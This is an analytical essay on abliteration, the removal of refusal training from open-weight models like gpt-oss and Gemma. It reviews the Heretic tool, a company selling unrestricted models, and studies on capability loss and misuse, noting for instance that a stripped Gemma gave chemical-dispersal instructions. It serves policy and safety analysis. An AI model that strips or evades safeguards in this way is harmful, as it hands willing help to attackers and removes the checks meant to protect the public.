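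The factual part of Weidmann's argument is hard to dispute for an abliterated model, since the edit contains no information about any hazardous subject. Anthropic, which sells closed models, abliterated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while the edited version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability, and thought it likely that governments and others would use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. Anthropic and Weidmann more or less agree about what the edit does, but disagree about whether that is a reason to worry.

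Weidmann's side also points out that refusals can harm legitimate users. A model usually has only the text of a request to go on. Someone testing an employer's network for weaknesses needs to know how an attack works, and may ask in the same words as an attacker. When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

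Several critics accept that unrestricted models have good uses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the research consortium NCITE, said that police might use one to simulate an attack. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, allows code that people could misuse, partly because it sees a "net benefit to the security community".

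For uses outside security, a guide to Heretic suggests fiction and roleplay, research, and models that follow their owner's requirements instead of "generic corporate policies". The research use is easy to defend, because researchers can learn what refusal training does to a model by comparing the original with a copy that lacks it. OpenAI made such a version of gpt-oss for its own tests, but outsiders have to make or download theirs. A novelist may want help writing a convincing poisoner, and other users may not want a company to decide which lawful questions they can ask on their own computers.

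Weidmann also objects on political grounds that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He is therefore working to keep his tool available even if websites take abliterated models down.

This argument is somewhat at odds with the comparison to a search engine. If unrestricted models matter so much that denying people access would make the distribution of power permanent, they probably matter to criminals too. Weidmann can reply that a powerful tool is still a tool, and that he would rather everyone had it. But that is an argument for accepting a risk, whereas "that's it" suggests the risk is small.

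Defenders of the derivatives can also say that a determined criminal doesn't need anyone to publish an uncensored model, and Woodward accepts this too. According to Akerman, a Financial Times journalist with no specialist hardware used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. If removing refusals is that easy, deleting every uncensored model from public websites would delay a serious attacker by about ten minutes.

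### Abliteration, the company

Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025 and named after the technique, sells access to models that, in its words, don't say no. Its recent models come from Chinese developers and are not derivatives of gpt-oss or Gemma, but the company's arguments would apply equally to such derivatives.

On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company complains of "refusal theater" that blocks legitimate work. It advertises to red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and to trust and safety teams, researchers, and defence and government contractors. One of its products generates training data that other models refuse to write. Some teams do need such data, since a program that detects harassment has to be trained on examples of harassment.

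The company's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers write their own rules, and a separate program applies them to each request, which it can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or pass to someone for review. In a sample log on the website, the program refuses a request for help harassing a co-worker.

The customer, rather than the developer, therefore now decides what the model may do. That seems reasonable for a bank that wants its security team to have more freedom than its call centre, but it gives no protection against a customer who is the attacker, because that customer writes the rules. A few limits don't depend on the customer. A spokesperson told Wright that the models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. By default the company keeps no record of what customers ask, which will appeal to firms with confidential work but presumably makes misuse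 harder to notice.

In October 2026 Abliteration launched a cheaper model, which it recommended to "defenders". Researchers had just disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, objected that attackers might want the new model just as much. TechCrunch had already found that the company's AI would write code to steal saved passwords and would help with a request to cultivate a dangerous pathogen. (Neither result says whether the help was any good.)

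Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". He also objected that American technology was helping people develop and run such models. Wright notes that no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards, and that the government's voluntary safety checks exempt open-source models.

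McGuire's complaint is about a hosted service rather than a published file. Abliteration's customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights, so the company could close an account, or a government could order it to. But a service also spares customers from needing the hardware to run a large model themselves. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, warns that the size of the largest open models protects the public only until someone hosts an uncensored one as a service "from a permissive jurisdiction". Abliteration launched its version of GLM-5.3 from California about a month later.

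### Why critics object

Critics can accept that abliteration teaches a model nothing and still argue that it makes the model more dangerous. *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's ability from its willingness to help. Ability limits how much the model could help a terrorist, and willingness determines how much of that help a particular person gets. A ready-made copy without refusals therefore lets an unskilled person use more of the model's ability, even though that ability hasn't changed.

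OpenAI's results on gpt-oss fit this argument, since web browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the gain in its biology experiment. So does the finding by the Financial Times and Alice, reported by Akerman, that a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 gave instructions for dispersing chemical agents and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The model didn't first need to be trained in chemistry, and an ordinary user of the original would not have gotten these answers. As with Abliteration's model, the summary doesn't cover how accurate or useful the answers were.

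Woodward objects to the scale of distribution. He calls the uncensored models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished copies to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that there may need to be "some conversations" with Hugging Face, a milder demand than a ban. The site's rules forbid models designed for attacks, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for them.

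How much the finished copy matters depends on how hard it is to make one. Suppose a person will go to at most an amount of trouble $t$ to get a model that doesn't refuse. Let $e_d$ be the trouble of downloading a finished copy and $e_m$ the trouble of modifying the original. Publishing the copy changes the outcome only for people with

$$e_d \le t < e_m.$$

Those with more patience than $e_m$ could have made their own, and those with less than $e_d$ won't bother either way.

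Tools like Heretic have greatly reduced $e_m$. Schwartz told NPR that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it. Alice, a security company with a commercial interest in such concerns, presents this as a reason for alarm. But the easier the tool is to use, the less a finished copy adds, because more people can make their own. The ease of abliteration is therefore a good argument against publishing the tool but a weaker one against publishing the models. Finished copies still make a difference for some users, because many people won't run unfamiliar software even for ten minutes, and someone whose computer can only hold a compressed model may not have the memory to edit the full one.

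If a criminal can easily do without a ready-made uncensored model, so can a security researcher, which weakens the case for publishing one. Publishers can't claim that these models are very useful to honest people but make no difference to dishonest ones, unless the two groups differ in skill or patience. Perhaps they do, since a novelist is probably less able to modify a model than a professional hacker is. But a lonely person with violent ideas may be no more skilled than the novelist.

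Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, 何 reports. This is hard to check, because people run these models on their own machines, where nobody else can see what they ask. Even if he is right, the critics' case could still hold, because a small minority of users could do enough harm to outweigh the benefits from the rest. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits of these models do not make up for the risks.

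The reply to the search-engine comparison is that a model may give someone more than a search would. Tech Against Terrorism, whose results appear in *Guardrails Under Test*, tried to measure this by giving 27 models requests for help with terrorism and comparing their answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar length of time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information.

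That is some evidence against the search-engine comparison, although a standard of one answer from each model is easy to meet when the whole test produced nearly 2,500. It is weaker evidence about derivatives, because only two of the 27 models had their safeguards deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, which mainly shows that such models comply.

Unlike a search engine, an uncensored model can also encourage its user. Hunter found it jarring to see abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. *Guardrails Under Test* likewise argues that small nudges add up over a long conversation, for instance when a model helps someone get over a hesitation. Tests of dangerous knowledge would miss this kind of harm, and the High threshold is largely irrelevant to it, since a model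 can encourage someone without knowing much biology.

OpenAI and Google both acknowledge that they can't take back published weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when models have dangerous capabilities. Flick makes a similar point about losing control after release.

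OpenAI says that gpt-oss stays below its High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, so a defender could accept AISI's statement but argue that the derivatives don't meet its condition about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, not the maker of any derivative, took the first irreversible step by releasing the weights, but publishing a derivative is a further one. Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model, and in October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations, but copies that people had already downloaded remain.

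George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried by how good the models have become. He said in November 2026 that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails", and told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Kurtz was talking about open models that are almost as good as the best closed ones, and gpt-oss, by then more than a year old, wasn't one of them. His point still applies to uncensored derivatives in general, because removing the safeguards from a strong model could do much more harm than removing them from a weak one.

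Neither AISI nor Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers should stop publishing weights. AISI says that open models can run privately, that providers can't change them or take them away, and that some safety research needs them. *Guardrails Under Test* calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field, and asks for refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model. Developers could then keep publishing weights, and Weidmann could no longer publish useful uncensored versions. *Guardrails Under Test* says that no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to build such refusals.

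### A divided view

Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, hasn't taken a side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker. He would like something between a model that its developer controls completely and one with almost no restrictions, and he wants researchers to study ways to customise models without removing every safeguard, according to 何.

Something like this middle position is possible with a closed model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber less restrictive for people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI can still revoke their access. The position seems harder to maintain with open weights. A developer could publish a version that answers security questions but refuses to help with bombs, and anyone could then use Heretic to remove the remaining refusals. The compromise might still help, because security testers who got what they needed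 from the official version would have less reason to download a copy that refuses nothing. The makers of such copies would then have fewer respectable users to cite in their defense.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of this argument depends on facts, starting with whether the edit reduces a model's ability. The company Abliteration says on its website that its models keep the original's full reasoning and coding ability. *Guardrails Under Test* says that stripped models can get measurably worse. If the company is right, both buyers and attackers get the full ability of the original model. If the edit does a lot of damage, the derivatives are less dangerous than their labels suggest, but also less useful to the researchers and security teams they are supposedly published for.

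Weidmann's defence also applies only to copies whose makers did nothing more than remove refusals. Stokel-Walker found a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its makers advertise as "built for offensive cybersecurity", which could mean extra training or could just be marketing. If cheap training can make gpt-oss or Gemma much more capable of dangerous tasks, then "it only answers" is true of only some derivatives, and OpenAI's worst-case estimate may be too low.

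Even if both sides agreed on ability, they would still have to work out who gains from a finished copy. That depends on how many people fall between $e_d$ and $e_m$, what they want, and whether the model is good enough to help them get it. Weidmann mostly considers researchers, Woodward considers ordinary criminals, and Hunter considers isolated people who might talk themselves into violence. These groups need different amounts of help, so a model that is useless to a skilled hacker could still matter a great deal to someone else.

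They would also have to agree on what to compare a derivative with. An uncensored gpt-oss is clearly more helpful to a criminal than the original model. It may or may not be more helpful than a search engine, depending on the question. It may add almost nothing to what an uncensored copy of a newer and stronger model offers, although the maker of that copy could make the same argument about the next one. Someone who cares about absolute risk would reject all three comparisons and ask how much harm people can do with the model.

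## Does removing refusals change what a model can do?

Most abliterated models score within a point or two of the original on general tests, a difference about as large as chance alone would produce. A few lose a lot of ability, and the check that makers commonly rely on can miss the loss. Large gains appear only on tasks that the original model refused.

### Two generations of Gemma, before and after

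The most detailed measurements come from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, in which Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, edited five pairs of older and newer models. One pair was Gemma-2-27B (2024) and Gemma-4-31B (2026). The other four came from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. The study did not include gpt-oss.

Young gave every model at least four edits. Three of these erase one or more refusal directions. The fourth adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model's internal response to a harmful request resembles its response to a harmless one. A program searched for the best version of each edit, and Young then tested those versions on 972 harmful requests that were meant to be kept out of the search, though 44 overlapped with it. WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise refusals, classified the replies. A model's residual refusal is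 the share of requests it still refuses after an edit.

Young also gave the models five ability tests made up of harmless questions. They cover knowledge in many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics that takes several steps of reasoning (GSM8K), following instructions exactly (IFEval), and writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). These are the results for the Gemma pair, in per cent:

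| Model and edit | Harmful requests refused | Knowledge | Maths reasoning | Instructions | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, original | 88.3 | 42.8 | 86.4 | 60.6 | 76.2 | 69.6 |
| One direction, basic | 73.8 | 42.3 | 86.0 | 60.6 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| One direction, refined | 45.2 | 43.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Several directions | 65.2 | 45.3 | 86.2 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
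| No direction | 26.6 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 61.4 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 89.3 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 71.4 |
| One direction, basic | 90.1 | 85.2 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 69.2 |
| One direction, refined | 40.4 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 70.0 |
| Several directions | 67.8 | 85.4 | 96.8 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| No direction | 0.6 | 85.2 | 97.0 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 67.2 |

Scores for knowledge, maths and instruction following barely changed. The largest change was a 2.5-point gain in Gemma 2's knowledge score, and Young treats differences of one or two points as noise. These results don't suggest that either Gemma model became more capable when it stopped refusing. That makes sense, because models don't refuse school maths problems on safety grounds, so refusals weren't hiding any ability that the edit could release.

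However, all eight of Gemma 4's coding scores fell, while Gemma 2 showed no such pattern. Gemma 4 solved 42 fewer of the 500 MBPP problems after the edit that erased several directions, and 11 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems after the edit that nearly eliminated refusals. The eight results aren't independent, because four edited versions are compared with the same original score on each test. If the original model got lucky on a test, all four will look worse.

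Removing refusals also didn't fully account for the damage. The edit that lowered Gemma 4's MBPP score most left it refusing 68% of harmful requests, while another edit cut refusals to 40% with almost no loss. So one can't infer how much ability a copy has lost from its willingness to answer.

One also cannot infer much about a model's resistance from a single failed edit. The basic edit did not reduce Gemma 4's refusals, and if Young had stopped there, this might have looked like a success for Google's safety training. Results also depend partly on chance. When Young repeated the search on two smaller Qwen models, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2.

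Some refusals are more stubborn than others. After the three kinds of edit that erase directions, Gemma 4 refused malicious-code requests 49 points more often than Gemma 2 on average, but refused the requests in public test sets about 7 points less often. A copy that someone labels "uncensored" may therefore answer most things and still decline to write malware. (The edit that doesn't use a direction got rid of nearly all the coding refusals as well.)

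A reply that doesn't refuse a request doesn't necessarily help with it. Across the edited models in the four larger pairs, a second automatic judge classed only 75% of the non-refusals as harmful. The rest presumably include evasions, harmless answers and confused replies. No human checked either judge's verdicts on these models, so the percentages may not be exact.

Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, including a copy of Gemma-4-31B. Four of the eight refused less often than Young's own best edit of the same model, and their average ability stayed within one point of the original's. A careful hobbyist can therefore remove most refusals from some models with little measurable loss of ability.

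These results cover only fairly short answers, because Young switched off the models' reasoning mode and capped reply length. Gemma 4 performs best when it reasons at length first, and a small fault has more chances to harm the result in a long chain of reasoning than in a short reply.

### Why a small first-token shift proves little

Makers of abliterated models often cite a low KL divergence as evidence that an edit did no damage. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's probabilities $Q$ have moved from the original's probabilities $P$:

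$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original starts its answer with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and the edited copy does so 80% and 20% of the time. Then

$$D = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037.$$

Heretic, the tool Young used, calculates this for harmless requests and only for the first token of each answer, which makes it quick. Young accepted only edits with a value of 0.1 or less, so the copy in this example would have passed easily.

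A useful answer may have hundreds of tokens, so an edited model can ruin many answers even if its first-token divergence is small. Suppose the original never makes a mistake and the edited copy has a 0.2% chance of a fatal one at each token. The first-token divergence is $-\ln 0.998 \approx 0.002$, a fiftieth of Young's limit. But the chance of finishing a 300-token answer without a mistake is $0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$, so the copy ruins almost half of its answers of that length.

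On Gemma 4, Young also tried a version of the refined edit that corrects for how the model's layers rescale their outputs. It lowered refusals by another 20 points and stayed within the first-token limit, but it also cut the HumanEval score by 53 points, from 92.7% to under 40%, and the MBPP score by 34. Knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by about 10 points each. The average loss over all five tests was 21.4 points, which implies that the maths score barely changed. A maker who checked only the first-token shift and school maths would have missed the loss of coding ability.

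Across 56 edited models, Young found no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in ability (−0.03). A measure based on whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48). It measures how much less probable the original model's complete answers are under the edited copy. Among the main edits, the one that removed nearly all of Gemma 4's refusals produced the largest shift, lowering the probability of a typical token in the original's answers from about 90% to about 68%. The edit had clearly changed the model's behavior on harmless requests too, though that doesn't make its answers bad, since there are many ways to write a good one.

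### What makers claim on their model cards

Most of the evidence about how removing refusals affects published gpt-oss derivatives comes from the people who made them. OpenAI's own refusal-free version kept its benchmark scores, but OpenAI made it through training and never published it, so the result doesn't establish how well an outsider's edit preserves the model's abilities.

The maker of *gpt-oss-120b-abliterated*, an abliterated copy of gpt-oss-120b, describes it in a model card hosted on Hugging Face. According to the card, the original refused all 100 harmful test requests, and the edited copy refused 26. The maker says the remaining refusals cluster in a few areas, including very specific requests about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If so, the copy still refuses many of the requests that matter most for OpenAI's High threshold.

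The maker reports a near-zero first-token divergence of about 0.000005 on harmless requests but gives no ability scores. The maker also acknowledges in the model card that a small share of answers start repeating tables after about 400 tokens, and attributes this to the edit. A first-token measurement cannot detect this problem because it appears later in the answer.

According to the same card, an abliterated gpt-oss-20b refused only 6 of 100 requests. The maker suggests roughly that refusals are easier to remove from the smaller model. Some of the gap between the two models may also come from a change in marking, since the maker says the judge is stricter than in older releases and now counts evasive or irrelevant replies as refusals.

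Hugging Face's *Dark-Pane* claims "Zero refusal. Zero capability loss." for an edited copy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The claim of no capability loss is based on 70 MMLU-Pro questions, of which the original and edited models each got 46 right (65.7%).

Seventy questions can't show that. If one treats them as a random sample of the questions someone might have asked, the 95% margin of error on each score is

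$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.657 \times 0.343}{70}} \approx 0.111,$$

or about 11 points either way. The edited model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 77%. Both models answered the same questions, which makes a direct comparison somewhat more precise, but to work out how much, one would need to know how many individual answers changed. The card gives only the totals. Two models can both score 46 while getting quite different questions right.

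The maker also used the same 70 questions to choose the winner from the ten versions listed on the card. Their scores ranged from 33 to 46, and the headline result is the highest. Choosing the highest score favours lucky versions. If ten models each had a true accuracy of 60% and their luck was independent, each would average 42 correct answers, but the best of the ten would be expected to get about 48. The real bias is probably smaller because versions of the same edit tend to be lucky on the same questions. A fair test would have scored the winner on new questions.

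The card also reports a larger comparison on 500 questions, with a z-score of −1.475, and concludes "parity confirmed at p < 0.05". The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a z-score between −1.96 and 1.96 means only that the test did not detect a difference at the 5% level. If both models scored around 66%, a z-score of −1.475 corresponds to a gap of about 4.4 points, presumably in the original's favour. The 95% interval would run from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 1.5, which is compatible with no loss but fits a moderate loss better.

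The claim about refusals has better support. Zero refusals in 842 requests would put the true refusal rate below about 0.4%, if the requests were representative and the maker counted refusals correctly. The model card doesn't explain how the maker counted them.

*Dark-Pane* also contains decent evidence that abliteration can hurt Gemma. The maker reports that the first stage of the edit removed every refusal with a divergence of 0.094 but caused a "significant MMLU-Pro regression". Mixing some of the original weights back in then recovered the lost ability. The weakest version on the list got 33 questions right, 13 fewer than the original, and that gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

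The method of counting refusals can matter as much as the method of editing the model. A simple way to count them is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". On the eight published models that Young tested, phrase matching over the full reply counted 22.9% of replies as refusals, while WildGuard counted 6.4%. Much of the disagreement comes from long answers that comply but include a disclaimer. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic judges with human labels on ten requests put to 20 models, none of them an edited Gemma or gpt-oss. ChatGPT-5's labels agreed closely with the human labels, phrase matching agreed less well, and gpt-oss's labels correlated negatively with them.

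Makers also tend to report results on the requests they used to tune the edit. The card for one edited Qwen3.8-27B lists 0 refusals out of 100. Young tested what appears to be the same model on the 972 separate requests, and it refused 26.4% of them. A card can therefore overstate a model's compliance as well as its capability, so it's usually safer to treat both figures as the maker's best case.

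### A more optimistic Gemma

Benchmarks with right answers can miss changes in judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested for such changes by asking Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a published abliterated copy to predict whether share prices would rise or fall over the next week, a nearly impossible task. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read the same analysts' briefs, and made 5,400 predictions about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks.

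The original Gemma never refused to make a prediction, so any difference between it and the copy was a side effect of the edit.

The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 16.0. An abliterated Qwen model by the same maker became 7.4 points more optimistic. Neither got better at forecasting, and all four models did about as well as a coin flip. The market rose over the period, so the optimistic Gemma would have made money in the good weeks. On the largest companies, however, it lost 0.61% in an average falling week, while the original roughly broke even.

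Fafuła argues that abliteration does not simply free a model to state its real opinion, partly because stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma but rose clearly in Qwen, even though the same person had edited both. Both abliterated models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. General damage isn't an obvious explanation either, since both still formatted every answer correctly. The abliterated Gemma was a little vaguer about what would change its decision, naming a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original.

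The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with one role and one maker's edits, so it can't show whether the copy would also be too optimistic about a user's plan for an experiment or a burglary. If it were, its advice would be more encouraging but no more useful. That would be closer to the worry about chatbots that encourage people to do risky or harmful things than to the risks covered by the developers' capability thresholds.

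Fafuła also had to discard an entire run because the published Gemma copy came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions. A chat template is the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The figures above come from a repeat run with Google's template. Someone who uses the copy as published might get worse results than the weights can deliver, and a tester who didn't notice the template error might wrongly attribute them to abliteration.

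### More answers, but not better ones

Studies of other models help to separate willingness from ability, though none of the results that follow comes from gpt-oss or Gemma 4.

In the earlier *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried four abliteration tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested the abilities of a few of the resulting models. School maths was the most sensitive skill. Depending on the tool and the model, the change in score ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, more than a quarter of the original score. Two of the tools changed it by less than 0.3 points on average. An abliterated model can therefore be a nearly perfect copy of the original or a badly damaged one, and Young's newer results on Gemma 4 suggest that better tools haven't removed the problem.

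In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three small Qwen2.5 models 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for help with misuse. Erasing a refusal direction while the models ran, without changing the weights, raised the average score on the legitimate tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Unsafe compliance, the share of misuse requests that got a procedural answer, rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

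This is a poor tradeoff for a security team. The models had refused only 17% of the legitimate tasks, so refusals weren't the main limit on their performance. Even the small gain is doubtful, because erasing a random direction raised the score to 0.47 and reduced refusals by just as much. Ordinary training on security tasks raised the score to 0.87.

Unsafe compliance rose from 3 replies to 14, out of only 30 (ten requests to each of three models). The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and these models have at most 3 billion parameters. David and Gervais also found that erasing four directions at once gave a similar task score with no rise in unsafe compliance, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

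Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, found much larger gains on a task that models often refuse. They wanted examples of insecure code to train programs that detect it, so they asked models to add a particular database weakness to safe Python code. They abliterated three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and security-scanning tools and two of the researchers checked the results.

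| Parameters | Original refused | Abliterated model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost never | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the code collection | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The largest model could already do this task but refused every question, so abliteration took it from useless to very good. The smallest model hardly ever refused, and removing its few refusals didn't make it competent. The score is $S = (1-\rho)\,a$, where $\rho$ is the refusal rate and $a$ is accuracy on the questions answered. Abliteration cut $\rho$ from 1 to about 0 in the largest model, which raised $S$ from 0 to about $a$. In the smallest, $\rho$ was already near 0, so $S$ could barely rise.

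A weak result after an edit could also mean that the edit broke the model. Carleo and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any edited copy that had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. More than 93% of the edited models' code was still valid Python, so the smallest model's failures look like a lack of skill. The experiment covers only one weakness in one programming language, and adding a known flaw to code is far easier than finding an unknown one in someone else's system.

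These results support both Weidmann's view that abliteration adds no knowledge and his critics' view that it can add a lot of practical help. How much help it adds depends on how often the original model refused the task and how well it would have done the task if it hadn't refused.

### The missing biology and cyber tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how well an abliterated or uncensored copy of gpt-oss or Gemma performs at hazardous biology or hacking. The Financial Times and Alice got alarming answers from a modified Gemma 3, but those answers could be wrong. There are many refusal tests, but they measure how often a copy answers, not whether its answers would work.

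General benchmarks can partly fill the gap because they help detect damage from the edit. If a copy keeps its score on a thousand academic questions, the edit probably hasn't erased much of its knowledge of biology or chemistry. A collapse in its coding score is good evidence that it has also become worse at hacking.

Benchmark scores can't show how much help a person gains from removing refusals, because the original model doesn't refuse benchmark questions. They are also weak evidence about long tasks. Each HumanEval problem requires one short function, while an attack on a network involves many dependent steps, and the original gpt-oss failed at those mainly because it mishandled its tools and stopped too early. An edit that adds a small chance of error at each step could leave HumanEval scores unchanged and still make such an attack much harder. For laboratory work, a multiple-choice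 score doesn't measure whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

For gpt-oss, a better substitute is OpenAI's test of a version that refused almost nothing, whose scores indicate roughly what an abliterated copy could do if the edit caused no damage. If that version has accuracy $a$ on a set of dangerous questions, a copy that keeps all its ability but still refuses 26% of them would score $0.74a$. If the remaining refusals are mostly on weapons questions, as the maker of the gpt-oss-120b copy reports, it would score less than that on a test about biological threats. Any damage from the edit would lower the score further. So a gpt-oss copy that has only been abliterated is probably no more capable than the model OpenAI tested, and may well be less capable.

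The same reasoning is of limited use for Gemma 4 because Google hasn't published scores for a version without refusals. Young's results show that an abliterated Gemma-4-31B can keep nearly all of the original's general ability, but nobody outside Google has the figures to judge how much that ability would help someone planning an attack.

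## Could further training have made these models dangerous?

Training gpt-oss on hacking or laboratory problems, instead of only removing its refusals, could in principle make it more capable than OpenAI's refusal-free version. OpenAI tried this, and the resulting model stayed below the High threshold. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the attempt was, and there are reasons to think a bigger one would have produced a more capable model, at least in cybersecurity.

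### METR's review

METR, one of the three outside reviewers of OpenAI's draft, published an account of its work in October 2025. It had examined OpenAI's method for testing whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It did not assess the model as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The draft that OpenAI sent to the reviewers described malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR also received transcripts of o4-mini's tests and a detailed description of the training data, and met the researchers. OpenAI then used the reviewers' advice when it ran the gpt-oss experiments, and METR judged the outcome from the published paper.

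OpenAI let the reviewers recommend only changes that concerned catastrophic risk, either improved the elicitation or added a test, and could be done within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. These limits make sense for a company with a launch date, but they meant that a reviewer could not recommend six months of data collection, even if they thought the experiment needed it. An attacker has no such deadline, because published weights stay available.

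METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it did remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to a request for clear criteria for High capability, and METR was less satisfied with that response than with any other.

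METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions about training the model harder, but two of the six requests for more tests.

Five of the six urgent recommendations led to changes that satisfied METR. OpenAI added biology training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory protocols, and reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. It also stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. METR had also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

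ProtocolQA received so much attention because of o3's earlier results. METR notes that when OpenAI tested o3, the model beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

### The unpublished threshold

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before seeing the results so that nobody can adjust them to fit. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

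Without a threshold, it is hard to say how much an imperfect experiment matters. Let $\hat C$ be the highest capability OpenAI managed to produce, $u$ the amount by which a better attempt would have beaten it, and $T$ the threshold for High. OpenAI's conclusion survives if

$$u < T - \hat C.$$

Readers can make a rough guess at $u$, but they can't calculate the margin on the right because OpenAI hasn't published $T$. The results for o3 give some idea of its size. Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as well below High in cybersecurity, while METR, discussing biology, describes it as close to the threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored a little below o3 in both fields, so an underestimate of a few points would probably be harmless in cybersecurity but could matter in biology.

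### Someone with more money than the attacker

OpenAI defined the attacker in its threat model partly by computing budget, which it set at seven figures in US dollars. METR's job was to judge whether the experiments were adequate for that attacker. METR notes that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider anyone with more money, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining of gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights for others to use.

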